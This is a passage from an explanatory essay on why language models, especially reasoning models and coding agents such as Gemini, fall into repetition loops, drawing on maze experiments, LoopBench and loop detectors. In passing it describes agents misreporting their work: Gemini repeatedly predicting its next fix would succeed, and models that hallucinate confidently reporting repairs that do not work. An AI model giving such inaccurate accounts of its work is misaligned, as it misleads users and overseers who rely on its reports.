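This is good evidence that the data matters, but the hiding experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the data from that of the network. The experiment kept the text the same but changed the attention to repeated words, which induction heads depend on. The same result would be expected if copying circuits cause loops and the treatment stopped those circuits from developing properly.

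*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, by Vera Zúñiga (2026), addresses the dispute by comparing 17 existing models. Each model sees only two tokens, picks the most probable next one, drops the oldest, and continues. Zúñiga started each model from 96 random pairs and counted how often it ended up repeating a single token forever. A model counts as a "funnel" if at least 30 percent of its runs end this way and at least 30 percent of all its runs end on the same token. Eight of the 17 models were funnels.

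Pythia and GPT-Neo are both transformers, the standard design for language models, and both were trained on a text collection called the Pile, but they behaved differently. The smaller Pythia model got stuck repeating one token in 43 percent of its runs, compared with 5 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The larger GPT-Neo models reached the same final token as Pythia, a line break, in more than half of their runs, but almost never stayed on it. The shared training text may therefore help determine which token a model reaches, but something else about the trained network determines whether it stays there.

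Vera Zúñiga cautions that the census settles little. It compares finished models, so it cannot overturn an experiment that changed the training. Pythia was the only funnel family among the models trained on the Pile, and the families also differed in their training schedules and in how they divide text into tokens. The very short window is a more serious limitation for explaining Gemini, whose log was vastly longer. In earlier work, Vera Zúñiga found that adding a nine-token prompt could change a model's category, and that in four of six models the single-token loops disappeared once the window reached 16 tokens.

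## Low temperature, hard steps and repetition as the easy option

The first premise of the pure-degeneration account is that loops begin for reasons unrelated to emotion. If that is right, some ordinary conditions should start them. The best-supported candidates are a low temperature and a step in the task that the model can't work out. Both can start loops in mathematics problems, where the text has no emotional content.

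### Loops on competition mathematics

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran nine reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. They collected 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures between 0 and 1, with no repetition penalty and a limit of 30,000 tokens per response.

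They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens, a *30-gram*, appeared in it at least 20 times. This definition is deliberately strict. When they required only ten tokens repeated ten times, the looping rate of one small model rose from 30 to 84 percent, but nearly all the extra responses they inspected were false alarms, such as a calculation that kept reusing the same expression. The strict definition detects *verbatim loops*, which are cycles of identical token sequences. The end of Gemini's log would easily qualify. If "I am a disgrace." is five tokens, six copies make a 30-gram, which occurs 81 times in 86 copies, counting overlaps. The 20-odd failed repairs before it would probably not qualify, because Gemini's comments on them kept changing.

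Every model looped under greedy decoding. Among three Qwen models, the looping rate was 76 percent at 1.5 billion parameters, 49 percent at 7 billion and 37 percent at 32 billion. Raising the temperature reduced looping in all the models and largely eliminated it at the highest temperature tested.

The Qwen models had learned to reason by *distillation*, in which a student model trains on text from a stronger teacher model. Pipis and colleagues compared another student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, directly with its teacher, QwQ-32B. The student looped in 30 percent of its greedy responses and the teacher in 4 percent. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher, so the difference must come from something the student failed to learn.

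The training text probably contributes too. Reasoning text contains a lot of restating, checking and starting over, and a model that has learned these habits has more ways to loop. Several ordinary chat models barely looped on the same problems, while reasoning models from the same families looped heavily. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) also reports severe repetition in most of the reasoning models it tested, which included both open and closed models.

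Problem difficulty also had a large effect on looping. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems by how often each model solved them at temperature 0.8, then compared how often the model looped under greedy decoding on the 20 hardest and the 20 easiest. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51 percent of its attempts at the hard problems and 13 percent at the easy ones. The exception was Microsoft's Phi-4 family, which looped more on easy problems. These models often found and presented the answer, then got stuck repeating sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text." They reached that point more often on easy problems, so a loop doesn't always mean that a problem is too hard for the model.

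### Two ways of getting stuck

Pipis and colleagues followed two of OpenThinker3-1.5B's greedy responses in detail. One problem pairs up the letters A to L at random, writes each pair as a two-letter word in alphabetical order, sorts the words alphabetically, and asks for the probability that the last word contains G. The model counted the possible pairings correctly, then repeatedly explained how a word is formed, in slightly different words each time. It briefly left this loop, restated the question a few times, and then repeated that "the word is the two letters in order" until it ran out of tokens. It never reached the useful observation that the last word can contain G only if no pair has both its letters after G.

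In the other response the model did move forward, but it kept making the same mistake. It had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. An algebra error implied that the last digit was zero, which isn't allowed. The model noticed the contradiction and started the argument over, only to make the same error and reach the same contradiction. It did this several times in a row.

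The first pattern is more like the end of the Gemini log, where the work stopped and only a statement was left. The second will be familiar to anyone who has watched a coding agent apply the same wrong fix five times. Pipis and colleagues propose a separate mechanism for each.

### Why the easy step wins

They call the first mechanism risk aversion, though the term refers to how probabilities are divided and not to an attitude to risk. At some point in a solution, the step that makes progress is hard to identify, while an easy step, such as restating a known fact, fits almost anywhere. Their Proposition 3.1 describes what a model will learn in the extreme case where it can't identify the hard step at all.

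Suppose there are n kinds of situation, all equally common in the training data. In situation i, the data takes the step that makes progress there, a_i, with probability 1 − p. With probability p it takes an easy step, a_0, which is the same in every situation. If the model cannot tell the situations apart, the probabilities that best fit the data are

q_0 = p for the easy step, and q_i = (1 − p)/n for each hard step.

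The proof is short. Training minimises the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the step that actually came next. Averaged over the n situations, this loss is

L = −p log q_0 − ((1 − p)/n) Σ log q_i

and the probabilities must add up to one. At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one step to another can't lower the loss. This means that each step's weight in the formula, divided by its probability, must equal the same constant μ:

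p/q_0 = μ and (1 − p)/(n q_i) = μ

So q_0 = p/μ and q_i = (1 − p)/(nμ). q_0 and the n values of q_i sum to 1/μ, which must equal 1, so μ = 1 and the result follows. There is no other minimum because the loss is convex.

If p = 0.3 and n = 5, 70 percent of the steps in the training data make progress. The model divides that 70 percent among five steps it can't distinguish, so each gets 0.14, while the easy step keeps 0.30. Greedy decoding therefore picks the easy step. If that step leaves the model in the same state, greedy decoding will keep picking it, even though the steps in the training data usually made progress.

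The easy step is more likely than any other single step whenever n is greater than (1 − p)/p. With p = 0.3, three confusable steps are enough. If the easy step occurred only 5 percent of the time in the data, 20 would be needed. A step that is fairly rare in the training text can therefore dominate once the problem is hard enough.

Real models can usually distinguish the possible steps to some extent, so the dilution will be weaker than in the proposition. A step in real text also has many tokens. This matters less, because a step's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and training raises both together.

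The proposition applies whatever the easy step is. For a coding agent, it might be running the tests again, announcing one more careful attempt, or apologizing. Gemini had to understand the bug to write a plausible next line of code, but "I have failed you" fits after any failed test. This is speculation, since nobody has measured these probabilities in Gemini, but it would give the pure-degeneration account a better explanation than accident for why the loop settled on self-reproach. But the account would then also depend on the model's training, because self-reproach can only be the easy step if the model already gives it a fair probability after a failure. A model trained to respond to failure differently would have a different easy step, or perhaps none that leads to a loop.

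### A maze with one hard turn

It is difficult to list every step a model might take in a mathematics problem, so Pipis and colleagues tested the idea on a small maze called a star graph, where all the possible steps can be listed. A start point leads to a junction, and five simple paths lead from the junction to dead ends, one of which is the goal. The model receives a scrambled list of all the connections and must write out a walk from start to goal.

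The training walks moved one step closer to the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Most points have only one way forward, so nearly every move is easy. At the junction, however, the model must choose the right branch out of five, which requires tracing a whole branch from the scrambled list. Earlier research had shown that models trained on next-token prediction fail to learn this choice. The model therefore splits the 0.7 evenly among the five branches, which gives the same probabilities as the worked example, 0.14 for each branch and 0.30 for going back.

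They trained an 85-million-parameter model from scratch on such walks. Under greedy decoding it mostly shuttled between the start and the junction, and it reached the goal in only 5.48 percent of mazes, compared with 20 percent for picking a branch at random. When they shortened the branches, so that the model could learn the turn, the loops all but vanished. (They later found that an error in handling padding tokens had affected these experiments, and retrained the models. These are the corrected figures, and the main conclusions survived.)

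A model that is too small for the task has the same trouble. On a version of the short-branched maze, a 12-layer model never went back from the junction to the start under greedy decoding. A two-layer model went back about 10 times per maze, and a one-layer model about 53 times. This plausibly explains why small reasoning models loop more than large ones from the same family.

The maze experiment also gives some evidence about where self-reinforcement comes from. With the original training data, the model's probability of going back stayed roughly constant or drifted down, however often it had already gone back. When Pipis and colleagues replaced one training walk in a thousand with a walk that only looped, this probability climbed towards 1 as a loop continued. In one setting at temperature 0.2, the average number of returns rose from about 6 to 34. A very small amount of repetition in the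 training text can apparently make loops hard to leave. This supports Li and colleagues' view that the data matters, although the model also looped without the added walks.

### Making the same mistake again

The other mechanism needs no hard step. In a second version of the maze, each training walk followed a random branch to its end and, if that was the wrong end, returned to the start and tried again. A model only has to guess to fit this data, and a perfect learner would give each branch a probability of 0.20.

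The trained model came close, but its probabilities were slightly uneven, and its top choice at the junction was the same on consecutive visits 80.46 percent of the time. Greedy decoding always picks the top choice, however small its lead, so the model kept trying the same one or two branches. It went down its most-used branch 11.84 times on average and solved 44.43 percent of the mazes. At the higher temperatures tested, it solved about 99 percent.

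At least part of this persistence comes from the trained network's fixed preferences and would be there without self-reinforcement, in which the model becomes more likely to pick a branch because it has just written it. Pipis and colleagues checked this by looking at the second most probable choice, which was also the same on consecutive visits 60.29 percent of the time. Greedy decoding never takes the second choice, so being ranked second doesn't put it in the text for the model to copy.

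Together, the two mechanisms can make a model likely to repeat a move that has just failed. In a maze with ten branches, the training walks took the right branch half the time and otherwise took one of four wrong ones, each with probability 0.125. Suppose the model can't tell the ten branches apart, tries one, and finds that it is wrong. It can now recognise that branch as one of the four wrong ones in the training walks, so it gives it a probability of 0.125. The other nine share the remaining 0.875, or about 0.097 each, so the most probable next move is to take the failed branch again. Pipis and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for the heavy looping they saw in that maze, where greedy decoding succeeded 15 percent of the time.

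If something similar happens in coding agents, a model could retry a failed repair because it failed, without having forgotten the failure or become discouraged. In the maze task, making the training walks slightly less likely to revisit a branch, by 0.1, eliminated greedy looping, and the model solved every maze.

### Repetition as a last resort

Loops appear when a model has to choose a step, as in mathematics and mazes, and also when it runs out of facts. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked models for more facts than exist, with prompts such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings", when the rings have only five. They used 95 questions of this kind, along with questions about invented people and requests for biographies of obscure people.

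Ivgi and colleagues use the term *fallback behaviours* for what a model produces when it lacks the knowledge to continue correctly. They describe three: hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements; degenerate text, which follows a pattern while varying the details; and exact repetition. Within a single answer, these tended to appear in that order. A model listed true facts first, then false ones, and then started repeating itself. The researchers compared the order of the answers with random orderings. For every combination of model and dataset they tested, the chance of such a regular pattern arising at random was below one in a hundred million.

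Stronger models hallucinate for longer before they start repeating themselves. Larger models in the Pythia family repeated themselves less and made more up. When asked about invented people, models with fewer than a billion parameters hallucinated about 15 percent of their answers, and larger ones more than 30 percent. Longer pretraining and instruction tuning also reduced repetition and increased hallucination, although the largest Llama 3 model more often stopped early or changed the subject. Removing the request for 25 answers didn't change the trend.

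The researchers tracked how repetitive a text became by dividing the number of different tokens in it by its total number of tokens. Wikipedia biographies of up to 512 tokens typically score between 0.7 and 0.8, but the weaker models' biographies fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens. A five-token sentence repeated 86 times would score about 0.01.

The end of the Gemini log fits this order surprisingly well. Gemini called itself a disgrace to a list of ever larger things, repeating one sentence pattern and changing only the object, which makes the list degenerate text in this sense. After "everything" and "nothing" there were few larger objects left to name, and exact repetition followed. The change from a list to a loop therefore needs no emotional explanation, because running out of objects is enough to account for it.

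The earlier part of the log fits these results less well. A strong model that can't fix a bug would be expected to invent a fix and announce success, and Gemini did keep predicting that its next attempt would work. But a shift from hallucination to repetition gives no reason to expect self-reproach in the comments in between. Ivgi and colleagues also studied only factual recall and left code to future work.

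Uncertainty here means *epistemic* uncertainty, a lack of knowledge about the subject. It is different from next-token entropy, which is very low when a model is looping. For example, a model may have no knowledge of a sixth Olympic colour but still give "blue" a probability close to 1 as the next word once it has started repeating the list.

### When there is no viable next action

People who explain meltdowns this way often say that the model had "no viable next action". The phrase can mean that no step would have helped, because the task was impossible or a necessary tool was broken. It can also be a claim about the model itself, that a helpful step existed but the model was very unlikely to take it.

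Pipis and colleagues' experiments provide a way to estimate the probability of a viable next action. At three points in the two responses described earlier, each just before a loop, they cut the response off and had the student and its teacher each continue it 50 times. They then used GPT-5, an OpenAI model, to judge which continuations made real progress. The proportion that did is an estimate of that probability for a given model, starting point, temperature and length of continuation.

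| Where they cut the response | Temperature | Student's continuations that progressed | Teacher's continuations that progressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating how the two-letter words are formed | 0.7 | 1 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| | 1.0 | 8 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| First contradiction in the digit problem | 0.7 | 19 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| | 1.0 | 21 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| A later loop in the digit problem | 0.7 | 10 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
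| | 1.0 | 27 of 50 | 42 of 50 |

In the letter problem, a good next step existed, because the teacher usually found it. The student found it in only one of 50 samples at temperature 0.7, though its true success rate could be as high as about 11 percent. Of the available evidence, this comes closest to a clear case of a model with no viable next action.

When the teacher continued from the last loop in the digit problem with greedy decoding, it looped in all five attempts, but 34 of its 50 sampled continuations at temperature 0.7 made progress. A model that loops under greedy decoding may therefore still be able to make progress, because greedy decoding follows only the most probable continuation.

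The same loop also shows that the preceding text matters. When the teacher continued from an earlier point in the same response, it corrected the mistake and solved the problem. Pipis and colleagues suggest that it looped from the later point because the text had already gone in circles several times by then. This is consistent with the first premise, as long as the text's confusion matters and not its tone. The experiment can't separate the effects of confusion and tone, because the student's text contained no despair.

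Google could run this test on the compiler session by restoring the files and log to their state before the first "I am a disgrace", letting Gemini continue 50 times, and counting how often a previously failing test passed within, say, ten attempts. A stronger model or an engineer starting from the same point would show whether the bug could be fixed at all. The excerpts printed in the press suggest that Gemini was not always out of ideas. In the passage where it predicts a stroke, it also names a specific bug and repair, so it had something to try at that point, whether or not the repair was right.

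### What a higher temperature changes

The worked example shows why raising the temperature helps. Each step is treated as a single token, with a probability of 0.30 for the easy step and 0.14 for each of the five others. Greedy decoding always takes the easy step. The model takes it 90 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.2, about 48 percent at 0.5, and the original 30 percent at 1. The average number of repeats before it does something else is infinite under greedy decoding and falls to 9, about 0.9 and about 0.4 at those three temperatures.

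But four of the five alternatives are wrong. At temperature 1 the model picks the right step with probability 0.14, compared with 0.70 in the training data. If it can always come back and try again, it needs about seven tries on average, where a perfect learner would need fewer than one and a half. Raising the temperature further barely helps, because even at infinite temperature, where all six steps are equally likely, the right one has a probability of only 0.17.

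The trained models behaved similarly. In a version of the hard maze whose training walks sometimes explored wrong branches, the model's walks at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. The model solved about 72 percent of these mazes. In the maze that required only guessing, the averages were almost the same, at 29.56 steps for the model and 29.92 for a perfect learner. On the mathematics problems, high temperatures removed most of the loops, but the student models still wrote longer responses than their teacher. Pipis and colleagues conclude that raising the temperature is a reasonable fix when a model's errors are small, but a stopgap when they are large.

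Adding randomness can also replace repetition with other errors. When Ivgi and colleagues raised the temperature of a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, it repeated itself less but hallucinated more and gave fewer correct answers. Top-p sampling had the same effect. In a coding session, the equivalent would be a model that repeats fewer lines but more often confidently reports repairs that don't work, which a user may find harder to notice than repetition.

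Low temperature makes loops much more common, but it can't fully explain how they start. Models sampled at temperature 1 have produced loops of digits as well as expressions of distress.

### What developers are told to do

Companies that release reasoning models have long known about the problem. Qwen tells users of its Qwen3 models to set the temperature to 0.6 when the model reasons before answering, and warns in capital letters against greedy decoding because it can cause "endless repetitions". According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), providers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, the user PhilippeEiffel quotes the model card for the newer Qwen3.6, which advises that reasoning tasks with thinking mode off use a temperature of 1.0 and a penalty on tokens that have already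 appeared.

Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0. It warns that a lower setting may cause "looping or degraded performance", particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning. The warning is what one would expect from Pipis and colleagues' results, and it is more specific than anything Google said publicly about the 2025 transcripts.

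Google's *Troubleshooting guide* lists causes of repetition. Several are mundane, such as a model printing endless hyphens while trying to line up the columns of a table. But the guide says repetitive text outside structured output can occur when the model "gets stuck on a request that it can't resolve". It suggests a temperature of at least 0.8, fewer instructions about how to think, and telling the model not to repeat itself. It separately attributes repeated tool calls to the model losing track of its earlier thoughts or having to call something that isn't available. So Google connects some loops with tasks that a model can't complete, although the guide doesn't mention self-reproach or the 2025 incident.

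The advice about temperature no longer applies to Google's newer models. Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google has deprecated the temperature and top-p settings, and its servers ignore any values developers send. Google also says that Gemini 3.6 Flash reduces "execution loop spiraling", but doesn't explain how. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* and Google's *What's new in Gemini 4 Argon*, the guide to a model that Google (2026) released on 13 October, both repeat the rule. Anthropic has made a similar change, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

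A developer therefore can't cause a loop in these models by setting the temperature too low, or stop one by raising it, so a careless temperature setting in the user's software can't explain a meltdown in one of them. It could still explain the 2025 session, since the settings for that session are unknown.

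## Loops of meaning in changing words

Before the 86 identical lines, Gemini kept making the same complaint in different words, and software that looks for repeated phrases would have missed most of this repetition.

### What a phrase counter detects

Two kinds of loop are looser than verbatim repetition. In a *template loop*, a sentence repeats with one or more words changed. In a *paraphrastic loop*, the text keeps returning to the same meaning in different words. Xu and colleagues produced template loops in their LoopGuard experiments by telling models to draft a text, correct it, expand it and start again. Once the output lost its variety, the corrections and expansions all followed one pattern.

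Gemini's self-reproach includes all these kinds of repetition. The 86 lines of "I am a disgrace" are a verbatim loop. The list before them follows a template, and Engadget quotes six of its sentences, from "I am a disgrace to my profession" to "I am a disgrace to all universes". The other example comes from the file-merging session, in which Gemini called itself a dunderhead, a half-wit, a nitwit and a dimwit, according to BGR's *Gemini Has A Major Confidence Problem*. BGR gives only the nouns, but the passage would be easiest to detect if each came in a sentence like "I am a dunderhead".

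Counting every word and every full stop as one token, the most frequent *n-gram* (a run of n tokens) of each length occurs this many times:

| Text | 3-gram | 5-gram | 8-gram | 30-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 identical lines | 86 | 86 | 85 | 81 |
| Six sentences with a changing object | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Four insults | 4 | 1 | 1 | none |

The strict 30-gram rule from the mathematics experiments detects only the identical lines. The detector that Lazaridis and colleagues built for tight and soft loops in Gemma 4 does the same, because it looks for exact blocks repeated at the end of a text or for identical lines in succession. Neither would detect a longer list of disgraces, because any eight consecutive tokens from those six sentences include an object that occurs only once.

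Counting 5-grams would catch the list but also raise many false alarms. To catch the insults, a detector would have to flag "I am a", which is far too common to be useful.

The insults share a template and also repeat a meaning, since "nitwit" means much the same as "dimwit". Other lines from that session have no shared template. BGR quotes "I give up", "I am not going to do anything else" and "I am done", which all express the same decision, though no two of them share a three-word sequence.

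### LoopBench

*Circular Reasoning* is the most detailed study of how loops of meaning relate to loops of wording. In it, Duan, Pang and colleagues tested 32 model configurations on LoopBench, a set of 700 problems. (The LoopGuard experiments used different test sets with the same name.) GPT-5 wrote 100 problems for each of seven tasks. Three tasks require arithmetic to hundreds of decimal places: square roots, long division, and Newton's method, which finds a root by repeated approximation. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, path planning, puzzles about who is lying, and puzzles about what a group of logicians can deduce. The instructions required models to show every step.

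At least one of LoopBench's published sample problems is impossible. The task is to find a path through a four-dimensional grid from (0,0,0,0) to (9,9,9,9), changing one coordinate by 1 at each move and avoiding every point in between whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3. Each move changes the sum by 1, so any path must pass through a forbidden point where the sum is 3. LoopBench may therefore partly measure what models do when a task has no solution.

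Duan and colleagues counted two kinds of loop. A *numerical loop* is a block of digits that repeats for more than 500 tokens. A *statement loop* is a sentence, or group of sentences, that recurs a set number of times. Both definitions require repeated wording, so the rates below exclude loops that repeat the same meaning in different words.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
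| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 24.3% | 5.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 9.1% | 6.3% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 17.9% | 0.0% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning on | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, reasoning on | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

The open models ran at a temperature of 0.6 with a mild repetition penalty, and the closed models ran with their default settings, so comparisons between them are rough. The numerical rates may also be slightly too high. One sample problem asks for 700 decimal places of the square root of 99,980,001, which is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer would end in 700 zeros and could count as a loop.

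Numerical loops were common in every type of open model. Statement loops occurred mainly in reasoning models, and none of the eight models without reasoning training had a statement-loop rate above 3 percent. The statement-loop rate also depended heavily on the sampling settings. In the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it fell from 61 percent at a temperature of 0.1 to 4 percent at 1.0, while the numerical-loop rate fell only from 31 to 15 percent.

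Difficulty alone doesn't explain these rates. The same DeepSeek model looped on only about 7 percent of problems from a mathematics competition and a set of graduate-level questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a statement loop in about two of 700 responses, even though the problems were chosen to cause loops. If the model behind the 2025 transcripts was similar, it rarely repeated whole sentences just because it was stuck on a hard task.

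### Inside a loop

Duan and colleagues looked inside two of the models, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and Qwen3-8B. When a loop began, entropy dropped abruptly towards zero. They also compared the models' *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. They took the same token, such as the "But" that opens a paragraph, in successive rounds of a loop and measured the cosine similarity of its hidden states:

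cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A similarity of 1 means that the two lists point in exactly the same direction. Deep in a loop, the similarity came close to 1 and the distance between the states fell almost to zero. By then, the model was doing nearly the same computation in every round.

Duan and colleagues attribute the loop's persistence to *V-shaped attention*. The models attended mostly to the first few tokens of the text and the most recent ones, with little attention to those in between. This normally works well enough, but once the recent text is repetition, most of what the model attends to is repetition too. They counted the last 128 tokens as recent. A five-token sentence such as "I am a disgrace." fills that stretch after 26 copies, and a long log of code and test results before it would receive relatively little attention.

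### Meaning repeats before wording

Duan and colleagues studied what happened before the wording repeated by averaging the last layer's hidden states over each sentence. They grouped the sentences of each response into 200 clusters with similar averages, then tracked the order in which the clusters appeared. In the cases they plotted, the model began to cycle through the same few clusters well before it repeated a sentence word for word. The researchers describe the model as already trapped in a loop of meaning during this phase, although its sentences were still worded differently.

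"Meaning" may be too strong a word for what the clusters capture. One published cluster contains "This seems like a complex problem" and "Wait, but that's not helpful", which are similar in tone and function but do not mean the same thing. Another is a more convincing example of shared meaning, since it contains several ways of proposing to think about the problem differently. It is safer to conclude that the models repeated the same kinds of move before repeating the same sentences.

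These moves were mostly expressions of doubt. Words such as "But" and "Wait" were unusually frequent just before a loop, and the models gave them unusually high attention. While reading the transcripts, Duan and colleagues also noticed that an admission of failure followed by another attempt often preceded a loop, as in "I think I cannot solve it. But maybe I can try ...". They did not test whether removing such sentences would prevent the loop.

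In one of their examples, Qwen3-32B had to work out which of twelve people were lying. It found two consistent answers, decided that a puzzle should have only one, and concluded that it must have made a mistake. It then repeated word for word a passage that began "I'm at a loss", promising each time to try another approach. But the model had already solved the puzzle, and it looped because it rejected the solution. If L, the twelfth person, tells the truth, there are eight liars, and if L lies, there are seven. Both cases satisfy all twelve statements, and no other assignment does.

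This makes Gemini's despair harder to fit into the account. A loop with an entirely logical cause can include an expression of helplessness, as the pure-degeneration account would predict. But the expression may also affect what the model does next, because "I must have made a mistake" gives it a reason to start again. If Gemini's self-reproach had a similar effect, the third premise would be wrong.

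*When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar phase before verbatim repetition. It distinguishes *excessive reflection*, in which a model keeps revisiting similar issues without progress, from *persistent looping*, in which it repeats identical content. The researchers trained a classifier on the model's attention to recognise these two states, as well as direct answers and useful reflection. The classifier was right about 90 percent of the time across five models.

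Some of the questions Zhang and colleagues used lacked information needed for the answer. When responses to these questions looped, the classifier gave the two abnormal states a combined probability of 50 percent after about 450 tokens on average, and verbatim repetition began after about 4,450. Most of the other loops came from prompts designed to cause them, and Zhang and colleagues say spontaneous loops were too rare to test systematically.

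Their attention measurements also suggest that circling around an idea is more than a weak form of verbatim looping. One measure compares how a model distributes attention over words in the prompt and over the same words in its own output, with 1 meaning the two distributions are identical. In a DeepSeek model, the average was 0.81 for direct answers, 0.71 for useful reflection, 0.39 for verbatim loops and 0.12 for excessive reflection. On this measure, excessive reflection was further from normal than verbatim looping.

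Researchers can also define a loop by the step a model returns to, whatever words it uses. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) counts a loop when a model resumes from a step it has already found to be wrong. With greedy decoding, this happened in 83 percent of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's failed attempts at competition mathematics and 52 percent of a 7-billion-parameter model's. With top-p sampling, the figures were 48 and 38 percent. Random sampling apparently makes a model less likely to return to a rejected step, but the model still often does so.

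Lazaridis and colleagues report that the two larger Gemma 4 models, when given room to continue, could spend thousands of tokens on the title of a single television episode, alternating between new versions of "I must be hallucinating" and "Let me start over". Some of these responses eventually settled into a fixed phrase, which the detector caught. Others kept changing their wording until they ran out of tokens, and the detector found no loop.

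### Predicting a loop

Duan and colleagues used the early phase to predict statement loops before any sentence had repeated. Their method adapts CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, a standard technique for noticing that a series of measurements has shifted. It works as follows:

1. Average the last layer's hidden states over sentence i to get a vector v_i.
2. Compute a score x_i = w · v_i + b, where w and b come from a classifier trained to distinguish looping text from normal text. A higher score means that the sentence looks more like part of a loop.
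3. Update a running total, S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + x_i − r), where r is the average score in normal text.
4. Raise an alarm if S_i stays above a threshold c for several sentences in a row.

Subtracting r makes the total fall during normal text, and the maximum stops it from going below zero, so a long normal stretch can't keep a later change from being detected. Suppose r is −1, the threshold c is 5, and seven sentences score 0, −3, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The total goes from 1 back to 0, and then to 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. If the rule requires three sentences in a row above the threshold, the alarm comes at the seventh sentence, because the scores together show a steady drift towards looping even though none is remarkable alone.

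Across the eight models tested, the method detected between 64 and 76 percent of statement loops before they began, with an average warning of 37 to 51 sentences, or roughly 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. This is good evidence that something detectable changes before the wording repeats.

The detector is much less convincing as a practical alarm. It also went off in 24 to 34 percent of normal responses, even though the researchers had set its threshold above the highest total in a sample of normal responses. Their test sets contained roughly as many looping responses as normal ones, but loops are rare in a deployed model. If 0.3 percent of responses loop, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro on LoopBench, a detector that flags 75 percent of loops and 30 percent of normal responses would produce about 3,000 false alarms and 22 or 23 correct ones in 10,000 responses.

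Intervening at an early warning seems to make a loop slightly easier to stop. Duan and colleagues inserted a sentence telling the model to conclude and answer. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model then finished its reasoning within 4,000 tokens in 88 percent of cases when they acted on the warning, compared with 80 percent when they waited for the repetition. The gains were smaller in most other models, and finishing did not mean the answer was right.

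### Farewells that don't end

Paraphrastic loops also occur when the model has no problem to solve. Researchers had two copies of the same model talk to each other for 30 turns, starting from open-ended prompts such as an invitation to discuss anything. With OLMo, an open model, some conversations turned into farewells that never finished. One copy wrote that it hoped the harbor of their conversation would remain a place of calm, the tides would bring peace, and the stars would guide the other's way. The reply kept the harbor and the stars but replaced the tides with winds, and then the tides returned. The wording changed from turn to turn, but the structure and sentiment stayed the same.

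The setup encouraged this, because neither copy could end the conversation and a polite goodbye invites another. Still, the result shows that a model can keep returning to a feeling without any failure or distress. Training also affected the loop's form. In a version of OLMo from late in supervised fine-tuning, all five conversations ended up repeating word for word. After further training, the topics were more varied and the farewells varied in wording.

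Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went from paraphrase to exact repetition within one conversation. While discussing climbing, they began revising a sentence about why difficulty grades vary between gyms. After several versions, they settled on one and sent it back and forth unchanged. Then they shortened it to "Grades are local" and repeated that.

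## Loops without emotional language in coding and computer-use agents

In December 2025, a user of Cursor complained that Gemini 3 kept getting stuck in the editor, where Gemini had called itself a disgrace five months earlier. The forum post, *Gemini3 infinite loop* (2025), reproduces the output. Gemini wrote "I'll submit", "I'll write", "I'll confirm", "Done" and "I'm done", went through the list again with "Okay" in place of "Done", and then kept repeating these ten very short sentences verbatim. Like the end of the 2025 log, the loop consists of first-person statements that do nothing for the task, but none of them is self-reproachful. Cursor's staff replied that they had seen related reports about Gemini 3 and asked for details, but the thread closed without a diagnosis.

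Similar reports date from the same summer as the "disgrace" log. In *Gemini 2.5 pro : stuck outputting the same message repeatedly*, a user asked for a routine reorganisation of some code. Gemini then repeatedly announced what it had done, apparently with great enthusiasm, until the user pressed stop. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro endless "planning next steps" loop*, a user asked for a summary of a codebase. Gemini wrote the file and then spent several minutes planning what to do next.

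Later versions did much the same. *Gemini 3 "I should always be" derailment* quotes a template loop of advice, including "If you are not sure, you should check your work." In February 2026 Carlos01, in *[Bug] Gemini 3.1 Pro leaking raw _thought blocks*, described asking how to start two common development tools and getting hundreds of lines of "Done", "Yes" and "End thought". (The user suspected that the model had missed its own signal to stop.)

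In these cases, the repeated wording matched the situation. Gemini repeated that it was finished after completing a task, and that it was a failure after a long series of failures. This is roughly what the pure-degeneration account predicts if the easy continuation is a comment on the current situation.

Even if neutral loops are very common, self-reproach could still make a loop more likely. In an invented example, 1,000 runs get stuck, and 50 of them contain self-reproach. If 30 percent of the neutral runs and 60 percent of the runs with self-reproach end in a loop, there will be 285 neutral loops and 30 with self-reproach. About nine in ten loops would be neutral even though self-reproach doubled the risk. Testing the third premise would require comparing the same model on the same tasks with and without self-reproach, which none of the agent studies below did.

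### Counting repeated tool calls

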